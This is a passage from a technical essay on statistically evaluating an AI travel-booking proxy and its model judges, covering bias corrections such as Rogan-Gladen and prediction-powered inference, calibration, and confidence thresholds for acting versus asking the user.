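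Disguising which model wrote an answer also helps a little. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, one Llama model's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. An evaluator could do the same by reducing each interpretation to a plain statement of the action, such as "book the $540 ticket with the layover". The judge would have no style to recognise, but it could still make the same wrong inference as the proxy from the same emails.

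Only new evidence about the principal can correct that inference. The judge might see bookings that the evaluator withheld from the proxy, a message to her husband about the trip, or an email explaining that her employer still owes her money. The support for this remedy is mostly indirect. In the digital-twin data, a person's earlier answer to a question predicted their later answer to it far better than a model could from much of their other survey data. So a judge with the right evidence could do far better than a more capable judge without it.

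The evidence should date from before the flight, since a later complaint may only reflect bad luck. The evaluator also has to keep the evidence out of the proxy's memory, or it will leak into the next test.

The best evidence to give the judge is the traveller's recorded choice. The judge then only has to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing, which is much easier than inferring what she wants. But this works only for cases she has answered. To use a model judge on the rest, the evaluator needs her answers to a sample of them, to measure how often the judge is wrong and correct its scores statistically.

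## Correcting a model judge with the principal's own judgements

Suppose a judge approves 89% of 1,000 interpretations that the traveller hasn't rated. For another 200, the evaluator has both the judge's verdict and the traveller's own choice, which she made before seeing the proxy's interpretation. She accepts an interpretation if it matches her choice.

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
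|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| She rejects | 45 | 15 | 60 |

The judge approves 95% of the right interpretations but also 75% of the wrong ones, so its 89% approval rate is weak evidence of the proxy's accuracy.

### Two ways to correct the average

Rogan and Gladen published the older method in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. Let m be the proxy's true match rate, s the share of right interpretations that the judge approves, and f the share of wrong ones that it approves. The judge's overall approval rate is then

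a = m × s + (1 − m) × f

and solving for m gives

m = (a − f) / (s − f)

In the example this is (0.89 − 0.75) / (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.14 / 0.20, or 70%.

The newer method is *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced. It doesn't use the two error rates. The evaluator measures how far the judge overstates the match rate on the cases the principal rated, and subtracts that gap from the judge's approval rate on the others:

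m = a − (judge's approval rate on the rated cases − her acceptance rate)

Here the judge approved 178 of the 200 rated cases, or 89%, while the principal accepted 70%. Subtracting this 19-point gap from 89% gives 70% again. The corrected result is right on average, however bad the judge is, because the judge's bias is the same in both of its approval rates and cancels out.

The two methods agree because the judge happened to approve 89% of both sets. If it had approved 91% of the 1,000, PPI would give 72% and Rogan-Gladen would give 80%. Rogan-Gladen divides by 0.20, so an error of 2 percentage points in the approval rate moves its result by 10 points. Errors in s and f also affect the result. If the judge had approved 48 of the 60 wrong interpretations instead of 45, f would be 0.80, and Rogan-Gladen would give 60% with the original 89% approval rate on the 1,000.

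Statisticians call the divisor, s − f, *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that approves right and wrong interpretations equally often. When the judge is good, dividing by J enlarges errors only slightly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used Rogan-Gladen to correct a model that decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. The model found 87% of the similar pairs and wrongly matched 3% of the others, so J was 0.84, and dividing by it would turn an error of 0.02 into one of about 0.024.

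The Rogan-Gladen correction also needs enough labelled examples of both classes. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelled sample for one film catalogue contained only three items that weren't in the catalogue, and the correction produced impossible negative rates for three of the four models tested.

### How many ratings a judge can save

The standard error of the PPI estimate is

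SE = √(a(1 − a) / N + (d − g²) / n)

where N is the number of cases that only the judge rated, n the number that the principal also rated, d the share of those on which the two disagree, and g the average gap between them. In the example d is 52/200, or 0.26, and g is 0.19, so the standard error is about 0.035. Using the traveller's 200 ratings alone, it would be 0.032. The evaluator would have done slightly better to ignore the judge.

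*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes poor predictions as merely failing to improve efficiency, which is a little generous to the original method. *PPI++* (2023) fixes the problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

m = her acceptance rate + λ × (judge's approval rate on the unrated cases − its approval rate on the rated ones)

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts, and a weight of 1 gives the original PPI. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the principal's. In the example it is about 0.36, which lowers the standard error to 0.031. At that weight, the judge's 1,000 verdicts improve the estimate as much as about 15 extra ratings from the traveller would.

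She would save much more with a judge that also approved 95% of the right interpretations but only 10% of the wrong ones.

| Standard error with 200 ratings and 1,000 judged cases | Weak judge | Good judge |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings alone | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.117 | 0.027 |
| PPI | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| PPI++ | 0.031 | 0.021 |

With the good judge and PPI++, her 200 ratings are as informative as almost 500 would be on their own. If the judge rated 10,000 cases, her ratings would be as informative as about 670. The limit is about 700, because even unlimited verdicts from the judge can multiply her effective sample size by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and hers.

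PPI beats Rogan-Gladen with both judges. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this holds generally for large random samples.

Judges as good as the second one may be rare. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In the paper's experiments, larger savings appeared only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. If a judge predicted the traveller's choices much better than her proxy did, she would probably want the judge as her proxy instead. The main exception is a judge that sees evidence the evaluator has deliberately withheld from the proxy.

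Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a formula for when Rogan-Gladen beats human ratings alone. If the proxy's match rate is 70% and the judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong interpretations, the judge must be right at least 87% of the time, even with unlimited cases to judge. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. PPI++ can use a less accurate judge, since its best weight can only help, but a judge that barely meets this lower requirement saves very few human ratings.

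How often the judge agrees with the principal is a poor guide to the judge's bias. The weak judge agrees with the traveller 74% of the time and overstates the match rate by 19 points. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 74% agreement could overstate or understate the match rate by as much as 26 points, or have no bias if its two kinds of error cancel. The evaluator should therefore report s and f separately.

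These methods correct only the average. Of the 178 rated interpretations that the weak judge approved, 45 were wrong. If about a quarter of its other approvals are also wrong, the evaluator still doesn't know which ones.

### The rated cases must be a random sample

All of this assumes that the cases the principal rated are a random sample of the cases the evaluator wants to correct. The simplest way to ensure this is to collect all 1,200 interpretations first, then randomly choose 200 for her to rate. Her complaints can't substitute for this sample, and neither can her answers to the proxy's questions, which mostly concern hard cases.

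The assumption fails when an evaluator reuses old ratings in a new domain. Suppose the traveller's 200 ratings are all of flights, and the evaluator uses them to correct the judge's verdicts on hotels. The result depends on what has changed:

| What is different about hotels | Judge approves | True match rate | Rogan-Gladen | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy is right less often | 85% | 50% | 50% | 66% |
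| The judge approves 85% of wrong interpretations, up from 75% | 92% | 70% | 85% | 73% |

Rogan-Gladen handles the first change correctly because it assumes only that the judge's error rates stay the same, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. But a judge with less information about hotels than about flights will probably have different error rates on hotels, and dividing by 0.20 then makes the mistake much larger. The evaluator can't tell from the judge's verdicts alone which change has occurred, so the evaluator needs some of her hotel choices.

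A similar problem arises with a new principal. A judge that approves whatever most travellers would like will wrongly approve more tickets for someone with unusual tastes. Correcting its verdicts with error rates from the first traveller, or from all customers pooled, would then make the proxy look better for her than it is.

A new version of the proxy can also make different mistakes, which the judge may find harder or easier to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can affect a comparison of two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's.

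Gemma was actually ahead, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using one set of error rates shared across models, widened that false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. PPI++, using separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times the true gap.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with a confidence interval for the difference. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates between models, but sharing them can be unsafe even without one. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind a model it was practically tied with.

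Changing the judge takes less work than changing the proxy, because the evaluator can run the new judge on the interpretations the traveller has already rated and measure its errors without asking her anything more. But her ratings must stay out of the judge's prompt and training data. Otherwise the judge will make fewer mistakes on the cases she rated than on the others, and the correction will be too small.

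### Checking the correction on held-out results

An evaluator can test a correction by fitting it to some of the human results and predicting the rest. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, did this with experiments from Upworthy, a website that showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. The researchers work at Spotify, which summarised the results in August 2026 in *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*

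The researchers took 417 experiments from 2013 to 2015 in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. The click rate was about 0.12 percentage points lower for the questions. GPT-4o-mini predicted each headline's click rate ten times, and they averaged the predictions. The averages implied an effect in the right direction, but only 39% as large.

The researchers then calibrated the predictions by fitting a formula that estimates real click rates from the model's predicted ones. They tried linear regression, which fits a straight line, and two more flexible methods based on decision trees.

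To check each formula, they put the experiments in date order, fitted the formula to the first 80%, and used it to predict click rates in the last 20%. They subtracted the predicted click rates from the real ones and averaged the differences. If the formula still holds, the average should be close to zero. An average more than about two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Method | Share of the human effect recovered | Average held-out error, in standard errors |
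|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected predictions | 39% | Not reported |
| Linear regression | 48% | 3.8 |
| Random forest | 68% | 1.6 |
| Boosted trees | 62% | 1.4 |

Linear regression failed the check, but the other two methods passed, and the researchers conclude that these two close the gap with the human effect. That conclusion is generous, because the methods recovered only about two-thirds of the human effect. The shortfall could be due to chance, but the data can't rule out a real one. Another limitation is that the check compares average click rates, and a formula can get the average right while getting the difference between two headlines wrong.

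The traveller's evaluator can run the same check by correcting the judge with her first 160 ratings and testing the correction on her last 40. With the weak judge and PPI, the margin of error would be about 16 points, so the check would detect only a large failure. A pass would also give no evidence about kinds of decision missing from those 40. Persson and colleagues make the same point about new experiments, and Spotify adds that a provider's update to the model may invalidate an old calibration.

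### Rescaling the judge's scores for each user

Some judges give a score from 1 to 5 instead of a verdict, and people use such scales differently. A 4 may mean "excellent" to one user and "barely acceptable" to another. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adjusted a judge's scores to each user's rating history. The data came from 90 Chinese-speaking users, who had rated 6,474 chatbot responses while planning recipes, gifts, trips or lessons.

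The judge, a small Qwen model, first received a summary of how the user had rated responses in the other kinds of task. It described, for example, what separated that user's 3s from their 4s. The researchers then tried two ways of rescaling the judge's scores:

- A *mean shift* adds the same amount to all the scores, so that their average equals the user's past average.
- *Distribution matching* keeps the judge's ranking but replaces its scores with the user's usual mix. If the user gave 5s to a fifth of past responses, the top fifth of the judge's ranking gets 5s.

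Agreement was measured with a form of kappa that penalises large misses more than small ones. On a subset of 20 users, it was 0.07 without the user's history, 0.28 with a summary of it, and 0.34 after either kind of rescaling, so most of the gain came from the history. Across all 90 users, the full method reached 0.36, compared with 0.30 for a baseline that reused the user's rating of a similar past response. Stronger judges did somewhat better, but agreement was still too low to trust individual scores.

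Rescaling also removes information the evaluator may need. Both methods force the judge's scores to match the user's past ratings, so a proxy that has become much worse will get about the same average as before. The methods can help identify a user's least satisfactory responses, but they can't estimate a match rate. To compare chatbots, the benchmark instead rescales against a reference distribution for each user, which preserves differences between the chatbots. Wang and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to screen models before testing them with people.

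### Probes for the judge's uncertainty

An evaluator could use a judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to check. As with a proxy, the evaluator can measure that confidence by asking for a probability or by sampling the judge repeatedly. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tests a third method, a *linear probe*, which is a simple formula that converts the numbers inside the model at the last word of its answer into a probability that its verdict is correct. The researchers fitted the formula to thousands of verdicts with known answers by minimising the Brier score, without changing the judge.

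They tested six judges on which of two chatbot responses people had preferred. The calibration error of the judges' stated confidence ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, and the probes reduced it to between 0.04 and 0.09. Sampling each judge ten times gave slightly better calibration than the probes for the two Qwen judges and much worse calibration for the Llama ones, and it took about ten times as much computing.

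The probes also did better than stated confidence on JudgeBench, a harder set of cases that they weren't trained on. They did worse on the easier RewardBench, where their calibration error was between 0.07 and 0.19, compared with 0.01 to 0.08 for stated confidence. The judges were right more often on RewardBench, and the probes' probabilities were too low. Radharapu and colleagues argue that such underconfidence is useful where mistakes are serious. But it also suggests that a probe's probabilities partly reflect how hard its training cases were, so an evaluator should recalibrate them for each new kind of decision.

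A probe requires access to the judge's internal states, which companies rarely provide for their commercial models. It also needs far more labelled verdicts than one traveller can supply. An evaluator would have to train the probe on other people's choices, then use the traveller's 200 ratings to check whether it detects the judge's mistakes about her.

If it does, the evaluator can use it to choose which cases the traveller rates next, or let the judge abstain when its confidence is low. Most work on prediction-powered inference assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although newer versions allow the plan to change as ratings come in. A fixed plan can still favour uncertain cases, as long as every case has a known chance of selection. If the traveller rates half of the cases where the judge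 is unsure and a tenth of the others, each rating from the second group should count five times as much as one from the first.

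## Setting the confidence at which the proxy may act

After an evaluator measures how often the proxy is right at each level of confidence, the traveller has to decide how confident the proxy must be to book without asking her. That depends on how bad a mistake would be for her and how much of a burden it is to answer a question.

Let W be the cost of a wrong act, A the cost of asking, and p the probability that the proxy's interpretation is right. Acting costs (1 − p) × W on average, and asking costs A every time. Acting is therefore cheaper when (1 − p) × W is less than A, which gives the rule

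act if p > 1 − A/W

Suppose the traveller needs 20 minutes to change a wrong ticket and one minute to answer a question. The threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 95%. If the proxy acts, she loses an average of 12 seconds when it is 99% likely to be right and four minutes when it is 80% likely to be right.

The rule works only if p is how often the proxy is right. If a proxy states 95% confidence but is right 85% of the time, acting takes an average of three minutes of her time per case (0.15 × 20), while asking takes one. She would be better off with a proxy that asked about everything, so the evaluator has to recalibrate the proxy before applying the threshold.

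The probability also has to be about what she wants. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent score its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in its next action. If a proxy is 99% sure that it can book the $540 ticket but only 60% sure that the traveller wants it, the rule must use 60%.

### When the costs vary

A single threshold makes sense only if every mistake costs the same. In the earlier example, an unwanted layover cost the traveller $130 and an unwanted nonstop at most $70. Suppose answering a question takes $10 worth of her time, and let q be the probability that she wants the nonstop. Booking the nonstop costs up to 70 × (1 − q) on average, and booking the layover costs 130 × q. Comparing these with the $10 cost of asking, the proxy should book the nonstop if q is above 86%, book the layover if q is below 8%,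 and ask in between. It therefore needs more confidence to book the layover (92%) than the nonstop (86%).

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any number of actions and questions. The agent estimates how much better its best action would be, on average, if it had the answer to each possible question. It asks the most valuable question if the gain exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts. In one test, a correct guess was worth 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. If a single question could settle the matter and asking it deducted 0.1 points, the threshold for acting would be 90% confidence for the animal and 99% for the disease, so no fixed threshold suits both.

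In another test, the agent predicted which of three flights a user would prefer, given that user's choices in five earlier rounds. Across all the tasks and penalties for asking a question, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It still depends on calibration because the agent uses the language model's stated probabilities. If the model is overconfident, the agent will underestimate how much it could gain by asking.

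The burden of a question also depends on when the proxy asks it. A question that takes one minute of the traveller's time at her desk may take ten in the middle of a meeting. That would lower the confidence threshold for acting from 95% to 50%, although waiting for the meeting to end is usually better than either guessing or interrupting. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) is an early treatment of this problem and uses a scheduling assistant called LookOut as its example. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes Horvitz's approach as weighing acting autonomously against the burden of interrupting, the value of a dialogue and the option of deferring.

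Her answer may also be wrong, because she misread the question or tapped "yes" without thinking. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of agents that remember their users' preferences, models asking as an action with a fixed cost and an answer that is sometimes mistaken. If a share e of her answers are wrong, and each leads to a wrong act, asking costs A + e × W and the rule becomes

act if p > 1 − e − A/W

With 2% of answers wrong, the threshold falls from 95% to 93%. *CAPTURE* doesn't present this model as evidence of how accurate real answers are. The error rate probably rises with the number of questions. In Anthropic's coding study, testers refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing fifty prompts.

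Sometimes the proxy can find the answer without interrupting anyone. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives an agent its probability of answering a question correctly now, its probability after looking something up, and a discount r for the delay. The lookup is worthwhile if r × (probability afterwards) is greater than the probability now. If checking the traveller's calendar would raise the proxy's chance of being right from 80% to 95%, the check is worthwhile at r = 0.9 (0.855 against 0.80) but not at r = 0.8 (0.76 against 0.80).

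### When the proxy can't reach the principal

All of this assumes that somebody will answer, but the traveller is on a train with no signal. The proxy then has to compare acting with whatever else it can do. If F is the cost of the cheapest fallback, the rule is the same with F in place of A:

act if p > 1 − F/W

If a mistake wastes 20 minutes and the fallback takes five, the threshold is 75%. The proxy may act on weaker evidence than before because the fallback now takes longer.

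The three main fallbacks are waiting, choosing something reversible, and declining to act. Suppose the proxy thinks there is a 60% chance its principal wants the layover and a 40% chance she wants the nonstop.

| What the proxy does | Expected cost to her |
|---|---|
| Books the layover | $52 (40% × $130) |
| Books the nonstop | $42 (60% × $70) |
| Waits until she is online, then asks | $30 ($20 likely fare rise + $10 question) |
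| Books a ticket she can cancel, then asks | $18 ($8 surcharge + $10 question) |
| Books nothing, so she travels another day | $150 |

The cancellable ticket is the best choice here. If the proxy had to book an ordinary ticket, it should choose the nonstop, even though the principal probably wants the layover, because wrongly booking the nonstop would do less harm than wrongly booking the layover. An accuracy score would probably count that choice as a miss. The evaluator should therefore record the proxy's interpretation separately from its action, so that a sensible precaution isn't mistaken for a misreading.

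A cancellable ticket helps only if the traveller learns of it in time to cancel. The proxy should send her both options and the cancellation deadline, since she may otherwise never notice that there was a choice. If the proxy waits for her answer before booking, it needs a plan for what to do if she is still offline when the fare is about to expire.

Declining makes sense when a mistake would be grave and irreversible, as with signing a lease or sending the traveller's passport scan to an unknown company. With a very large W, the threshold is so close to 100% that no realistic test could show the proxy meets it. The traveller can avoid some of these problems by stating a default before she leaves, such as "if in doubt, book the nonstop".

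### Accuracy against coverage

The evaluator can find out how much time a threshold would save her by plotting accuracy against coverage. She sorts the held-out cases from most to least confident and moves down the list. At each point, coverage is the share of all cases she has reached, and accuracy is the share of those reached that the proxy got right. The example below has 200 cases, where each mistake takes up 20 minutes and each question takes up one.

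| Proxy acts on | Right among those | Right in the latest 50 | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.00 minutes |
| The top 50 | 98% | 49 | 0.85 |
| The top 100 | 95% | 46 | 1.00 |
| The top 150 | 90% | 40 | 1.75 |
| All 200 | 82.5% | 30 | 3.50 |

Letting the proxy act on the top 100 cases, where its accuracy is exactly 95%, saves the traveller no time compared with answering every question herself. The proxy was right on only 92% of the second fifty, so acting on those took 1.6 minutes of her time per case, which cancelled the time she had saved on the first fifty. The proxy should stop where its accuracy on the next cases falls below 95%, even if its average is still higher, because the threshold applies to each case.

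The shape of the curve depends on resolution. If a proxy's confidence carries no information, its curve is flat, and asking the principal about its least confident cases doesn't make it more accurate on the rest. Recalibrating with a single increasing function moves the point on the curve that a stated 95% corresponds to, but leaves the curve itself unchanged.

### The data-permission study

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off using people's decisions. In the study, 205 adults in the United States imagined training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether it could share particular data, such as passport or payment details, with the tools it needed for a task. They could choose "always share" or "never share", or answer yes or no for that occasion and have the assistant ask again next time.

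The researchers scored only "always" and "never" answers from people who had given such answers in at least five scenarios, which left 7,563 decisions by 181 people. One predictor was a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which was given each person's earlier decisions and some personal information. Another was a score computed from the decisions of similar users. A third was the language model with the similar-user score's most confident recommendations added as evidence.

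| Predictor | Accuracy on all requests | Accuracy on its most confident requests | Coverage of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, using its stated confidence | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Score based on similar users | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Both combined | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

The similar-user score was the least accurate overall but the best at picking out the requests it would get right. If a proxy acts only when it is confident, its accuracy on those cases matters more than its overall accuracy. However, the score can't assess kinds of data for which it has no earlier answers, so a proxy that meets new situations every day would often have to fall back on the language model.

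Whether any of these predictors is good enough depends on how much time mistakes and questions take. If a mistake takes 20 minutes and a question takes one, letting the combined predictor decide every request would take an average of about 3 minutes per request. Letting it decide only the quarter of requests it is most confident about, where it is 94% accurate, would average 1.03 minutes, slightly more than asking every time. Using the similar-user score instead would lower the average to 0.96 minutes, less than three seconds faster than asking every time. If a mistake took only five minutes, the combined predictor could decide every request at an average of 0.75 minutes.

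The study also shows that a proxy predicts more accurately when it has a person's own history. Without any, the combined predictor was right 66.9% of the time. A rule that always shares would have done better, at 69.3%, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions were to share. With a person's answers to one to four earlier scenarios, the predictor's accuracy rose to 77.7%.

The biggest limitation is that the study scored only "always" and "never" answers. On average, people said "always" to about 34% of requests and "never" to about 11%, and they wanted the assistant to ask again for the rest. The combined predictor was confident on about a quarter of the scored answers, which is only about 12% of all requests. The study doesn't report how confident it would have been on the requests where people wanted to be asked again. If it were often confident on those too, it would be making decisions that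 people had explicitly kept for themselves.

The errors also differ in seriousness. The combined predictor would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person refused, and withheld it in 14.8% of the cases where the person agreed. Wrongly withholding data may lead only to an extra prompt or a failed task, but the person can't take back a passport number once a company has it. A proxy should therefore need more confidence to share than to withhold.

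Accuracy varied widely between people. The combined predictor was right every time for 12.7% of them. It averaged 97.6% for the fifth of people it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. It was right only 49.0% of the time for one person, who generally shared data about travel, health and their smart home but refused in finance, shopping and social life. Wu and colleagues suspect that the predictor wrongly extended this person's willingness to share to the domains where they refused, or the reverse. They suggest setting thresholds for individual users or domains, and this person needs both.

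The predictor did worst on some of the data that a booking proxy needs most. It was right about payment details only 59.1% of the time, and it refused to share them in 87.5% of the cases where people were willing to. By contrast, it made no mistakes about hobbies or fitness goals, on which most people agreed. A proxy with this record could safely mention that the traveller likes hiking, but it should ask before using her credit card.

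Even a perfect predictor would have copied some questionable choices, because people agreed to share data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly believed a task required it. The data were also imaginary, so people may be more careful with their real data.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

In the earlier example, the proxy was right on 49 of its 50 most confident cases. A proxy with an error rate much higher than 2% could easily get that result by luck, so the traveller can't conclude that the true rate is 2%.

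The simplest way to rule that out is to test the proxy on cases chosen at random from those it would act on, and see whether it makes any mistakes. If its true error rate were 5%, the chance of no errors in n independent cases would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. So 59 cases without an error are enough to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 5%.

| Cost of a mistake, if a question costs 1 minute | Threshold | Cases needed without an error |
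|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 29 |
| 20 minutes | 95% | 59 |
| 100 minutes | 99% | 299 |

One mistake raises the requirement in the middle row from 59 cases to 93, and two raise it to 124. The evaluator has to fix the number of cases in advance, because someone who keeps adding cases until the proxy passes will eventually pass a bad proxy. The last row requires more cases than the 200 one traveller can supply, so for decisions with stakes that high, the proxy should ask her, however confident it is.

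Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use the same reasoning to choose a threshold. They designed the method for model judges, which give a verdict only when they are confident enough, but it suits a proxy equally well if the principal's own choices replace the human verdicts. It works as follows:

1. Choose a target error rate, such as 10%, and a strict starting threshold.
2. Count the held-out cases above the threshold and the errors among them.
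3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which so few errors would still occur at least 5% of the time.
4. If the bound is within the target, lower the threshold a step and repeat. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

In the earlier example, one error in the top 50 gives an upper bound of 9.1%, which meets a 10% target. Five errors in the top 100 give 10.2%, which misses it. The proxy may therefore act on the top 50. Neither threshold would meet a 5% target. The evaluator should start with enough cases above the threshold to make a pass possible, which for a 5% target is at least 59.

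Jung and colleagues tested the method on judges that compared summaries, aiming for 90% agreement with people. They set the threshold on 500 randomly drawn cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. Accepting verdicts whenever GPT-4's confidence was 90% or more met the target in only 42% of the runs. Choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on the 500 cases, with no margin for sampling error, met it on the test cases in 47.5%. A result near 50% is expected, because a threshold that only just passes on one sample is about as likely to fail as to pass on the next.

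Their method allowed a 10% chance of failure and met the target in 90.8% of runs, while giving a verdict on 55.7% of cases. On votes from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, it met the target in 91.0% of runs, compared with 0.1% when GPT-4's confidence was taken at face value. The comparison is imperfect because their method also tried two cheaper judges before GPT-4.

The method's way of estimating confidence doesn't carry over to a proxy. Jung and colleagues have the model imitate several annotators and measure how much the simulated annotators agree, so the judges tend to abstain where people disagree. But people can disagree about layovers while this traveller has a firm opinion, so their disagreement is a poor reason to interrupt her.

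In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge decides whether factual answers are correct. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains only if its confidence is still too low. A proxy could likewise search the traveller's calendar and emails, and ask her only if her intent is still unclear.

In one experiment with a target error rate of 20%, a judge could accept 5% of its verdicts without search and 74% with search. When it reviewed its own verdicts instead of searching, it could accept 7%. Much of the gain from search seems to come from the different prompt, because a control that used the search prompt with the results left blank reached 57%. The retrieved evidence, which the paper credits for the gain, added another 17 points.

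Their method also shows what can go wrong when an evaluator picks the best of many thresholds. The judge has one threshold for verdicts before the search and another for verdicts after it. The researchers tried every pair and kept the one with the highest coverage. The statistical bound holds for any single pair, but a pair chosen from many may have done best by luck. When the researchers corrected for this, coverage fell from 74% to 30% in that experiment and from 82% to 5% on another set of questions. They consider the correction far too cautious, and in their tests the uncorrected thresholds stayed within the target on average.

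If an evaluator picks the best of five thresholds, the standard correction for multiple tests raises the number of error-free cases required from 59 to 90. An evaluator with 200 cases should therefore try only a few thresholds or test them in a fixed order, as Jung and colleagues do. Testing in a fixed order needs no correction.

These guarantees limit only the average error rate over all the cases the proxy acts on, so the rate can be higher in one group, such as the second fifty in the example. They also assume that the cases used for calibration are independent and drawn from the same mix as future ones. A guarantee based on many customers together is little evidence of the proxy's accuracy for someone like the person whose permissions the predictor got right 49% of the time. The guarantee also lapses when circumstances change. Badshah and colleagues found that their thresholds still worked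 after three months of changes to web search results, but they advise recalibrating whenever the task or either model changes.

### What a rule for asking has to distinguish

A proxy can be perfectly calibrated and still ask at the wrong times. Suppose it is 93% confident in every booking and right 93% of the time. With a threshold of 95%, it asks its principal about every trip, which takes her a minute each time. But it might be right on 99% of the trips she takes alone, which are two-thirds of the total, and on 81% of those with her family. If its confidence reflected this difference, it could book the solo trips and ask only about the family ones. The average time she loses per trip, counting wrong bookings, would then fall to about 28 seconds.

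Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove a general version of this for systems that pass each case to either a person or a model. A rule based on calibrated estimates makes the best possible assignments if and only if it separates the cases where the person is more likely to be right from those where the model is, so it doesn't need to make any other distinction.

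In their setting, either party can be mistaken and asking is free, but a proxy's principal is nearly always right about her own choice, so the threshold that matters for the proxy is the cost threshold. The rule has to separate cases in which the proxy is more than 95% likely to be right from the rest. Confusing 97% cases with 99% cases doesn't matter, because the proxy should act on both, but confusing 97% with 85% would lead it to act when it should ask, or ask when it should act. An evaluator with few cases should use them to check groups that might fall on opposite sides of the threshold, such as flights and hotels, or solo and family trips.

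Some information is known only to the person, such as the traveller's lunch with her friend in Madrid. If the proxy's records don't mention it, this booking looks the same as all the others, and the proxy can at best give the probability that is right for such bookings on average. Nalisnick and colleagues show that a rule limited in this way generally does worse than one based on all the information. The two do equally well only if the hidden information never changes who should decide.

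The traveller can remove this limit, though more held-out cases and better calibration can't. If the proxy asks her before she boards whether anything is unusual about this trip, she can mention the lunch, and her answer may settle several later decisions about flights, hotels and trains.

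## Checking that the result holds when the proxy acts

The traveller's proxy has passed its test, and she now lets it book alone whenever its confidence is above the threshold she chose. But the test only had it answer questions about tickets, so its score may not hold when it buys them. Even if the score holds at first, it may drop later.

### Judging an action and taking it

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models check with a user when they should. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some background and one proposed action, such as deleting a file. A model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times. Three computer-science students also labelled the scenarios, and their majority choice served as the reference.

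The core of the benchmark is 48 *matched pairs* of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see it. In one pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting to 3 p.m. One user asked for that, and the other asked only for a list of calendar conflicts.

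The pairs show that a system can have a high agreement score without responding to most of the differences that ought to matter. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule for choosing what to do: ask for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases suggesting that something is missing, ask for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise act. The rule agreed with the students on 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, though it would probably do worse on new scenarios because Pochampally wrote it after seeing these. Its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models' decisions shifted in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of them.

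However, a model that reacts to a difference may still be wrong about it. The students' votes moved in the expected direction in only 20 of the 48 pairs, fewer than for any model. When the user hadn't requested the action, every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points, but the students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. Some pairs also differed in more than the intended feature.

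An evaluator can avoid this problem by having the traveller answer both halves of each pair. The evaluator might take a booking from her test and change only the length of the layover, from nine hours to two. The proxy should switch tickets if and only if she does.

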